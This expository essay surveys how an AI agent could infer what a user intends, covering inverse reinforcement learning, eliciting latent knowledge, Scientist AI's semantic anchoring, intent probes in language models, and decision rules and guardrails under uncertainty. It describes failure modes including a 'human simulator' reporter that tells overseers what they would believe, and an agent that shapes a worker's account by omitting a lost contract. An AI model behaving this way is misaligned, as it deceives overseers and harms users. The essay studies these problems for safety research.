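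The other ambiguity arises when an action's result is uncertain, because behaviour then reveals only the average value of the possible results. Suppose that a drive automatically backs up a deleted folder nine times in ten, and that the worker's choices show deletion to be worth 10 on average. Deletion could be worth 10 with or without a backup, or it could be worth 20 with a backup and −80 without one, since 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−80) is also 10. The agent can ignore the difference on this drive, but on a drive with no backups, deletion is worth either 10 or −80, and the worker's past behaviour provides no evidence about which.

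Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any value wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment. They note that the result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome, which seems the right assumption when the outcome is lost files.

Ambiguity about the intention behind behaviour matters more for some purposes than for others. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. The ambiguity is therefore tolerable for an agent that does the expert's job in the expert's environment, but this result does not cover an agent that has new powers or moves to a new setting.

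Results from 2025 and 2026 describe this limit in more detail but do not remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that when the reward depends only on the situation and the action, expert behaviour alone determines it up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite sets of situations and actions to much more general spaces. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes estimation possible by using a normalisation to select one reward from each set of equivalent ones, but the selection is a convention, and the person's actual reward may be different. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set by assuming that the true reward has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.

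Other people also make intentions harder to infer, since the worker may be compressing folders only to avoid an argument with a colleague. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that preserves how the players in such settings respond to each other, instead of trying to recover the exact reward. Observing a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even to find such a reward.

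### Telling wants from mistakes

All these results assume the general form of the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person if p(R) equals the behaviour we observe. They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that limited data is not a problem.

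It turns out that every reward is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner. Among the compatible pairs are three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. Applied to the office worker, they are:

- The worker wants nothing, and has a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The worker wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational about it.
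- The worker wants to avoid everything they do, and gets it wrong every time.

Some explanations fit a person's behaviour even though no one would take them seriously as descriptions of a colleague. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the natural response, preferring simpler explanations as scientists do when many theories fit the data, doesn't help to rule these out.

The complexity of a planner-reward pair here means the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so any compatible pair contains a full description of the behaviour and cannot be much simpler than the shortest such description. Each degenerate pair consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

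A sensible account of the worker also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and which seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible account takes 1,000 extra bits, a simplicity prior favours a degenerate one by a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000. Further observation can't correct this, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

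A worse account reverses every sign in the sensible account's reward and replaces the planner with one that minimises whatever reward it is given. The behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer. Under this account, the worker has been trying for years to destroy the signed contract but has failed because of consistently bad judgement. An AI agent that adopted the reversed reward would help destroy the contract.

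Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the degenerate and reversed pairs, assuming a programming language in which the basic operations are short to write. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, citing evidence that people disagree, between cultures and even with themselves, about what counts as rational. The reversed pair is a problem without the conjecture, because it is as simple as the sensible one. The result is directly relevant to Scientist AI, whose prior favours simpler theories.

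### What could narrow the possibilities

Watching people in varied environments reduces the number of rewards that fit a given planner. Rawat and Rust report that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward up to a constant. In the example, seeing the worker use a drive without backups would show whether a lost file is worth 10 or −80. But varied environments don't show which planner is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the worker would do everywhere, and still can't choose between the pairs of planner and reward.

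Behaviour doesn't fully determine what an agent believes or wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can conclude about an agent whose internal model of the world is only partly identifiable. It examines which actions remain possible once conditions change, which is often the more practical question. It would help the office agent to know that a worker who has only ever compressed folders might welcome or hate a mass deletion.

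Armstrong and Mindermann recommend *normative assumptions*, claims about what people want or how they reason that observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. Every method described so far relies on them. The Boltzmann formula rules out the reversed worker by requiring that better actions be more probable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do the same by modelling people who at least try to reach their goals. These assumptions are weak and believable, and they eliminate the most absurd pairs, but they don't determine whether β is 0.1 or 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that ambiguity will never realistically disappear from IRL, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

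Language is the most promising addition to behavioural evidence for an office agent. Behaviour on a drive with backups can't distinguish 10 from −80, but the sentence "that folder has our only copy of the contract" nearly does. The nearest formal result is about comparisons. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare short stretches of possible events, the noise in their answers follows a known pattern, and the data are unlimited, then the answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. An interviewer can ask about possible events that haven't happened, such as a failed backup.

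But speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. A planner that produces the opposite of what the worker wants would also produce false statements about those wants. To use the sentence about the contract as evidence, the agent must assume that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is also normative, but most people would accept it.

A predictor could avoid the problem by estimating only behaviour. All the compatible pairs give the same prediction of whether the worker would object to a deletion, because objecting is itself behaviour. The agent would then be guided by the worker's reactions, which has the weakness already noted in training on approval. To infer what the worker wants from these reactions, the predictor would have to learn from human writing how people ordinarily tell a wish from a mistake.

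## Does the model mean the same thing by an intention as the human does?

A predictor's variable for "wants" might not match what people mean by the word, and its representation of the things people want can also differ from theirs. The office worker pictures the shared drive as a cupboard, where removing old folders makes room. Suppose that, like many storage systems, the drive stores identical blocks of data only once. Deleting an old folder then frees no space if a current folder uses the same blocks. The worker's request is about the space the old folders take up, but nothing on the drive exactly matches that description.

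To take its objective from the worker's intention, the agent therefore needs a reliable link between the worker's concepts and the variables in its model. Without one, the agent can receive the correct probability for a sentence and still pursue the wrong objective.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that this difficulty affects nearly everything people value. He models a person as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so the difficulty doesn't come from bias or carelessness. Most of the variables in the person's model of the world are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's moods from light and sound, and their values are about these inferred things. They care about the actual state of these things, not their own estimate of it. If someone you know went missing ten years ago, you can want them to be living happily even if you will never find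 out whether they are.

A person who wants ghosts to be happy wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI system to help. The *pointers problem* is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and to say what "correspond" means.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds, some of which include a genocide in an obscure country. The person ranks worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The system may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. An evaluator who approves a clean-up without noticing the missing contract misleads the system in the same way. People could rank the system's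 actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions don't fit their concepts, as genetic engineering wouldn't fit those of a premodern thinker in another of Wentworth's examples.

An AI system that adopts the person's model also adopts the mistakes in it, and deletes folders without freeing any space, but if the system uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth expects some concepts to carry over between models. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and is useful for prediction, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise it. The concept of an intention probably carries over for the same reason, since it is hard to predict people without supposing that they are trying to do things. But the predictor also has to understand what the worker's intention is about, and "old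 folders" is a less natural category than "tree".

### When the agent's model changes

The same mismatch can arise within a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model, it faces an *ontological crisis*, because the goal may have no definite meaning in the new one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms as distinct objects, it can no longer tell how good a given state is.

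De Blanc's remedy is to translate each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and then use the old goal to score it:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Here φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The method looks for a φ and a reverse map that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate that result back, we should get nearly the same answer as predicting it directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings should also match.

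De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other position was worth 0, as most people would expect.

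The answer is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give the new second position a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. We can't tell from the corridor's structure whether the person who set the goal would be half satisfied with the middle. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. It also requires both models to be written out in full, which nobody can do for the office worker's.

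### A reporter that learns what people would believe

Perhaps the predictor already represents the answer somewhere, and developers could train another component to read it out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each one, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast people like best. The forecast looks equally good whether the diamond is safe or a thief has tampered with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly in the second case, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way.

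The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases that are simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do well in training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports that it is in the vault or in the robber's pack.
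- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers whenever people judge correctly, so they fit correctly labelled training data equally well. When a thief fools the camera, only the direct translator reports the theft. If some of the human answers in the training data are wrong, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. In announcing this work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is close to Wentworth's problem.

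For intentions, the corresponding failure is a reporter that predicts what the user would say they wanted. Suppose developers collect 1,000 past requests and label each with the user's later account of what they wanted. The account is right in 970 cases, but in the other 30 the user has forgotten, or finds it easier to say that the result was what they had in mind. A reporter that predicts the user's account matches all 1,000 labels, so it fits them better than one that always gives the true intention, which matches only 970. The developers could remove the 30 wrong labels only if they knew which ones they were.

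Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose straightforward questions about the outside world and set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. A worker's intentions are harder to check than the diamond because nobody can observe them directly, whereas someone can walk into the vault and look for the diamond. But workers usually know what they want, so their accounts are better evidence than a guard's opinion about a diamond seen on a screen. The two reporters would agree about most office requests. They are most likely to disagree when the agent has influenced the worker's account, for example by sending a report that doesn't mention the missing contract.

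Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator, each with a possible counterexample. One way is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations. If two situations are almost identical but the tampering is obvious to people in only one of them, a human simulator will report it only there, which looks suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. For a large enough predictor, this might take less computation than translating honestly. They think this counterexample is far from conclusive and that some consistency check might still favour honest translation.

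### Anchoring meaning in language

LawZero's answer also relies on consistency. In an ordinary probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples, but hidden causes have none. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about Scientist AI, Bengio proposes using a sentence to give each variable its meaning. Language is compositional, so a system that has learned from many sentences can interpret a new one about something it has never observed. Tagging claims, as described earlier, then separates "X is true" from "someone wrote X", and users can query the first.

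A predictor could still attach an unusual meaning to a sentence, but Bengio and colleagues argue that *semantic anchoring* should prevent this. For example, the predictor has to use "The worker wants to keep the contract" consistently with its paraphrases, its translations, and its implication that the worker would mind losing the contract. It must also explain what many people communicate at different times. The same words describe both the hidden fact of what the worker wants and what people claim about it, so using one representation for both compresses the data best. An unusual meaning for "wants" would complicate the predictor's model and generally fit the related evidence worse.

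Some ambiguity may remain, and the design requires the predictor to express it as uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues say a predictor has *semantic coverage* if it never confidently rules out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically justify doing so. They assume, but do not prove, that enough data and computation will produce this property, and their claim that the predictor is accurate depends on this assumption. They propose to test it with pairs of almost identical queries, such as one about a fact and one about a claim of that fact, and with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

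Bengio acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the predictor may represent a truth internally and still answer "unknown". But the earlier accuracy argument still applies to its confident answers, and he considers this sufficient for safety, because a guardrail can block any action that the predictor doesn't confidently rate as harmless. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the risk that the meanings of latent variables drift. He has arguments that they won't drift but cannot completely rule it out, and suggests checking the meanings against those of a normal language model.

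### Testing the answer on "this is what the user intended"

Measurements can help establish what statements about chemistry mean, but there are hardly any verified examples of a statement like "the worker intended the agent to delete the old folders". The evidence that could establish its meaning is almost entirely what people say and do.

Suppose the predictor treats "intended" as meaning "would say they intended". Paraphrases and translations wouldn't expose the mistake, because the predictor would make the same error with every version. Texts in which people's intentions differ from what they say would be more useful, such as "I said yes, but I didn't mean it", or novels and court records in which people lie about what they were trying to do. A predictor with the wrong meaning would have trouble explaining these texts, because under that meaning nobody could intend one thing and report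 another. This is good evidence that anchoring would rule out the crudest human simulator.

It is less likely to rule out a predictor that takes "intended" to mean "what a sensible, well-informed narrator would conclude they intended". This reading fits almost all the same texts as the true meaning, because narrators also distinguish what people say from what they mean. The two differ only when the narrator would be mistaken, and writing contains few reliable records of mistakes that no one noticed. Comparing the predictor with a normal language model wouldn't help much either, since the language model learned from the same narrators.

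For most office requests, the judgment of a sensible colleague who knew all the facts would be a good enough substitute for the worker's intention. The colleague would rarely be wrong about what the worker wanted, and the ordinary concept of intention may not be any more precise than that. The substitute is riskier if the agent controls which facts the colleague sees, or if it does something people have little experience of judging, such as reorganising forty thousand folders in an afternoon.

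The assurance about confident answers doesn't cover a wrong reading. After the email about the audit, the probability that the worker would object to the deletion was 0.72, so the probability that the agent may delete was 0.28. Suppose this worker also says yes to everything, so that asking provides no information, and the probability of the worker saying "yes, I intended that" is 0.995. With the payoffs used earlier, deleting is better than compressing only if the agent thinks the probability that it may delete is at least 0.945. An agent that mistakes the 0.995 for that probability will delete, even though the correct figure is 0.28.

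A predictor that has settled on the "would say" reading reports 0.995, so the agent deletes the folders. This answer matches the posterior for the sentence as the predictor understands it, but the expected value of deleting is actually

0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × (−100) = −69.2.

If the predictor gives the correct reading a weight of only 10%, it reports

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.92,

and the agent compresses the folders instead. A little uncertainty about meaning can therefore prevent a lot of harm, provided that the predictor still considers the right reading at all.

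### Looking for the user's goals inside language models

No trained Scientist AI exists to test, but researchers have looked for related representations in ordinary language models. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) applied a linear probe to six models from four families to test whether they represent what the sender of a message is trying to accomplish. The probe could read this intent from the models' activations even when the models had to infer it from context. A control for emotional tone indicated that the probe was not simply detecting warmth. The models represented the intent more reliably than they acted on it, although some acted correctly on the particular intent studied. This is encouraging for the proposal because a predictor might be able to use information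 that the model's ordinary replies leave out.

Other work reads out a model's beliefs about the user more generally. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract these beliefs from activations. The decoders outperformed asking the model directly, worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave when the researchers edited its internal state. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* are language models that answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In one test, they identified a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at without saying.

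Both kinds of system resemble the reporter in the vault example, so what they learn depends on their training signal. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains its system to predict the model's behaviour. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer questions about the model. The system therefore depends less on human judgements about what the activations mean, and it can accurately identify attributes the model has inferred about the user. But these inferences may be wrong. Choi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. A faithful decoder would show that the assistant held this belief, but not whether it was true.

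Some seemingly relevant studies examine the model's own goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found internal signals that represent the next sub-goal in a programming task. These signals could trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, and a probe could translate them into words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a navigation task. The best probe predicted the next move with 66.49% accuracy (chance is 25%) and all of the next five moves with 7.3% accuracy (chance is about 0.1%). These results suggest that models can represent short-term plans and a rough outline of later steps, but a model's plan for a task can differ from what the user wanted.

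A successful probe may also detect the wrong thing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts earlier work in which probes trained to detect true statements failed on simple negations, possibly because they had learned features that only correlate with truth. The representation that is easiest to read is also not necessarily the best one for controlling behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the internal directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment differed from those that best change them in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The same study transferred probes between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text, and the transferred probes reached 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Different models therefore seem to organise these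 concepts similarly, but this may be because they learn from similar text, so it is weak evidence that their concepts match a person's.

In a stronger test for intentions, researchers could privately assign people goals, so that each request's purpose is known independently, and have them write requests that competent readers tend to misunderstand. If a probe trained on ordinary requests recovered the assigned goals from a model that had enough context to infer them, that would be evidence that the model represents more than a typical reader's interpretation.

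## How is a probability distribution over intentions turned into an objective?

Before the office agent can decide what to do, someone has to choose a rule for combining the probabilities with the payoffs. Different rules can lead to different actions from the same posterior. To compare them, we assume for now that the probabilities are correct and that they concern what the worker really wants.

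### Four rules

Let P(h) be the posterior probability of hypothesis h, and U_h(a) the value of action a to the worker if h is true. The table compares four rules for choosing between deleting and compressing. It uses the original posterior, in which D (the agent may delete old folders) has probability 0.80, and a more confident one in which D has probability 0.98.

| Rule | The agent picks the action a with the | D at 0.80 | D at 0.98 |
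|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable intention | highest U_h*(a), where h* is the most probable hypothesis | delete | delete |
| Expected reward | highest Σ P(h) × U_h(a) | compress | delete |
| Worst case | highest minimum of U_h(a) over all h | compress | compress |
| Probability threshold | most space freed, if the chance of harm is at most 5% | compress | delete |

An agent that follows the most probable intention would delete the folders even if D had a probability of only 0.51. Expected reward weights K, the hypothesis that the agent must keep the folders, by its probability. If D has a probability of 0.98, deleting has an expected reward of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8, compared with 4 for compressing. The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities, so a single far-fetched hypothesis can rule out an action.

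A compromise is to average only the worst outcomes, called the *lower tail*, that make up a chosen share of the total probability. With D at 0.98 and a share of 50%, the tail for deleting contains all of K's 0.02 and 0.48 of D's probability. Its average is (0.02 × (−100) + 0.48 × 10) / 0.5 = 5.6, so the agent deletes. With a share of 10%, the average is −12, so the agent compresses. A share of 100% gives the ordinary average, and a small enough share gives the worst case.

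The threshold rule depends on how likely the harm is but not on how bad it would be. If losing the folders had a value of −1,000 units instead of −100, deleting at a probability of 0.98 would have an expected value of −10.2. The agent would still delete them, because the chance of harm would still be 2%.

### Averaging produces an ordinary reward

The expected-reward rule goes back at least to 2011, when Daniel Dewey proposed it for agents that don't know in advance what to value. A LessWrong page on *value learning* describes his agent as considering every possible utility function and weighting each by its Bayesian probability.

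Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) divides the work between two agents, much as LawZero later separated its predictor from any agent built on it. The first-stage agent only learns: it observes people interacting with many other AI systems, which Hibbard assumes are safe, and reports the most probable model of the world, including each person's values. The second-stage agent uses this model to simulate how people would rate possible futures, and maximises an average based on their ratings.

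Hibbard's design therefore combines two of the rules in the table. If D and K are possible states of the worker within one model, the second-stage agent averages over them. If they belong to different models, the first-stage agent reports only the more probable model and so discards K before any averaging.

Averaging has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the developer computes the posterior once and doesn't revise it while the agent acts. Each hypothesis h has its own reward function R_h, and the agent passes through situations s₁, s₂ and so on. Its expected total reward is

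Σ P(h) × [R_h(s₁) + R_h(s₂) + …] = R̄(s₁) + R̄(s₂) + …, where R̄(s) = Σ P(h) × R_h(s).

The two sides are equal by the *linearity of expectation*, which lets us sum over situations or hypotheses first and get the same result. R̄ is an ordinary fixed reward function, and an agent that maximises it behaves exactly like one that maximises expected reward over the whole posterior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point and objects that planning this way ignores the uncertainty that the inference was meant to provide.

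For the shared drive, R̄ consists of two numbers, −12 for deleting and 4 for compressing. If the developer installs these and discards the posterior, the agent makes the sensible, cautious choice and compresses the folders. It never asks first, because the answer can't change either number, and asking and then compressing is worth only 4 − 1 = 3. Because the average is taken only once, the agent also has no reason to defer to the worker. If the worker says that the folders can go, deleting them still scores −12 and the agent still compresses.

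Dewey's original rule does not fix the posterior in this way. As a LessWrong discussion of *value learners and wireheading* explains, his agent keeps updating its distribution over utility functions as it acts and observes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that even a learning agent has a single combined reward function:

R(H) = Σ P(R_i | H) × R_i(H).

Here H is the entire history of the agent's actions and observations, and the R_i are the candidate rewards. Because H includes the worker's answers, deleting after a "yes" can score differently from deleting without one. The agent may therefore have a reason to ask. This is in line with a theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions. But the agent's actions can also affect what it learns, and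 *Pitfalls* describes cases in which an agent that can influence the learning process does worse according to every candidate reward.

### The scale problem

To average over hypotheses, we have to measure their payoffs in the same units, and behaviour doesn't reveal those units. Suppose we divide every payoff under K by 20, so that deleting costs 5 instead of 100 and compressing is worth 0.2 instead of 4. A perfectly rational worker for whom K is true would still choose compression every time, but the averages become

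delete: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7
compress: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.24

and the agent now deletes the folders. The posterior is the same as before, and each hypothesis still ranks the actions in the same order. As noted earlier, the worker's mistakes don't reveal the scale either, unless the agent already knows how rational the worker is.

Hibbard acknowledges that different people's utilities can't be put on a common scale unambiguously, and assumes that restricting them to values between 0 and 1 is good enough. Different hypotheses about one person's intentions raise the same difficulty. Suppose we rescaled the utilities under each hypothesis so that the better of these two actions scored 1 and the worse scored 0. Deleting would score 1 under D and 0 under K, while compressing would score 0 under D and 1 under K. Deleting would then have an expected utility of 0.8, against 0.2 for compressing.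 This normalisation makes losing the contract exactly as bad as freeing somewhat less space than possible, so averaging does no better than following the most probable intention.

A better approach is to find something that matters equally under both hypotheses. In the example, interrupting the worker lowers the payoff by 1 unit whether D or K is true. Dividing K's payoffs by 20 would shrink that loss to 0.05 under K, so we can rule the division out if we assume that interruptions are equally annoying either way. This assumption is reasonable, but the worker's behaviour can't confirm it, because only one of the hypotheses is true of the worker. It is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argued inference requires.

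### Treating a written reward as evidence

Developers who don't trust their own reward function can still use it as evidence. *Inverse reward design* (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer intended. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly defines agents that learn the true utility function from the reward signal they receive while acting.

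The central assumption of IRD is that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the environment they are thinking about. If w is the written reward and r the true one, then

P(w | r) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, according to r, of the behaviour that w produces in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the problem, the agent must know this environment, the alternatives the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under a given reward.

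For example, suppose the developer of the office agent wrote "one point per gigabyte freed" after testing it on drives that held only temporary files. A true reward with a heavy penalty for deleting contracts would have produced the same behaviour on those drives. The developer was therefore equally likely to write this reward whether or not they care about contracts, so the agent should not change the probability it gave to the penalty beforehand. An agent that took the reward literally would conclude that contracts don't matter.

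Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward that should get a robot to a target, by dirt paths rather than grass where possible, but forgets that lava exists. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. The robot could tell the terrain types apart in the easier versions, but in the harder ones it saw only 50 numbers for each square, none of them designed to indicate lava.

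Robots that optimized the reward exactly as written often went through the lava. Robots that used IRD reliably avoided it in the easier versions, and did almost as well in a harder one where the written reward was a linear function of the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the familiar terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The experiments involved no human designers and assumed that designers' errors are unsystematic.

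The robots avoided the lava only because the researchers combined IRD with a worst-case rule. They sampled possible rewards from the posterior and chose the path that did best under the least favourable ones. If they had maximised expected reward instead, samples in which lava is good could have cancelled out samples in which it is bad. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several such rules, which take the worst case separately for each state, take it once for the whole path, or compare each state with a baseline. In Lavaland, taking the worst case for each state was substantially more robust than taking it once for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because a single sampled reward then has to be pessimistic about only one type of terrain, not all of them at once.

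Worst-case rules need the baseline because they depend on where zero is set under each hypothesis. Suppose we add 200 to every payoff under K, so that deleting is worth 100 and compressing 204. The worker's choices under K don't change. Both actions' averages rise by 40, so the action with the higher average also stays the same. But both actions now have their worst outcome under D, where deleting is worth 10 and compressing 4, so the worst-case rule deletes.

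Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. One option is to give the starting state the same value under every hypothesis, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the average behaviour from training as the reference worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. An office agent could use the drive's current state as its reference point and count every change as a gain or loss.

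### Pessimistic agents

A pure worst-case rule takes every hypothesis into account, however implausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, restrict it to the more plausible ones. Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, including which actions bring reward. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold s. It then follows the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

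Suppose model D has probability 0.8 and model K has probability 0.2. An agent with s = 0.75 considers only D and deletes the folders. With s = 0.95, it must also consider K, so it compresses the folders instead.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it which events to avoid. For any such event E, such as the loss of the signed contract, one of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, any observation that counts against this model counts equally against the true one. If s is high enough, the model stays in the set, so any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of zero and the agent prefers a different policy.

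The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − s) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the doom-predicting copy divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the agent needs s = 0.9999999 for a guarantee of 99%. Cohen and Hutter reply that w could be quite large in practice if the agent first learned from many actions chosen by a *mentor*, a person or a trusted policy.

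The mentor also makes up for the agent's reluctance to explore. At each step, the agent estimates how well the mentor would do, using a world model and a model of the mentor drawn at random from its posterior. It hands the decision to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if all its available actions have a worst-case value of zero. The agent defers because its designers added this rule to the worst-case calculation. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over falls to zero.

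The result is impressive because it doesn't require a definition of "bad". But without one, the agent also avoids good things that have never happened before, such as creating a useful archive. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and its safety guarantee covers a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. The performance guarantees hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent.

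### Blocking on any plausible reading

Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a guardrail that allows for ambiguity in a safety rule when checking another AI system's actions. It identifies the plausible interpretations of the rule, estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The phrase "at least one" makes this stricter than averaging. Suppose the safety rule is "don't destroy anything the office needs". On one reading, which has a probability of 95%, this means files that people use. On another, with a probability of 5%, it also covers files that the law requires the office to keep. Deleting the old folders has no chance of causing harm on the first reading and a 90% chance on the second. The average is

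0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%,

which is below a 5% limit, so a guardrail that averages would allow the deletion. One that requires the action to be safe on every plausible reading finds a 90% risk and blocks it.

Bengio's earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, argues that an AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. But the post's formula compares the threshold with the joint probability P(H, harm | a), the probability that hypothesis H is true *and* harm follows, given action a. In the example this is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. The joint probability for a single hypothesis can never be higher than the total probability of harm, so at the same threshold this formula blocks no more actions than averaging does. It needs a much lower threshold to be as strict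 as the post's wording suggests.

A difficulty with the verbal rule is deciding which readings count as plausible. A guardrail that excludes readings below 1% would include the 5% reading. But if that reading were split into ten narrower ones, one for each type of legal document, at 0.5% each, the guardrail would exclude them all. Cohen and Hutter's method of covering a share of the total probability is less sensitive to this, since covering more than 99% would include at least nine of the ten.

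The harm estimate may also be inaccurate because the network had limited training. Bengio and colleagues propose putting a confidence interval around the estimate and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. For example, if the guardrail estimated a 3% risk but the interval ran from 1% to 8%, it could compare the 8% with the limit and refuse.

In the architecture that *AI Safety* (2026) describes, a deployment layer uses the predictor to estimate the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty of an action, such as installing a software patch, and compares these estimates with safety thresholds set in advance. The predictor doesn't set the thresholds, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a 5% risk to an office's files is acceptable.

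### An agent that asks about two goals

A guardrail only rejects actions, so some other system has to propose them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast, Bengio sketched an *agentic Scientist AI* in which the predictor would help with both jobs. Developers could ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and also a safety goal, and build a policy from the answers. The simplest version would give each action the score

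P(user goal achieved and safety goal achieved | action, context).

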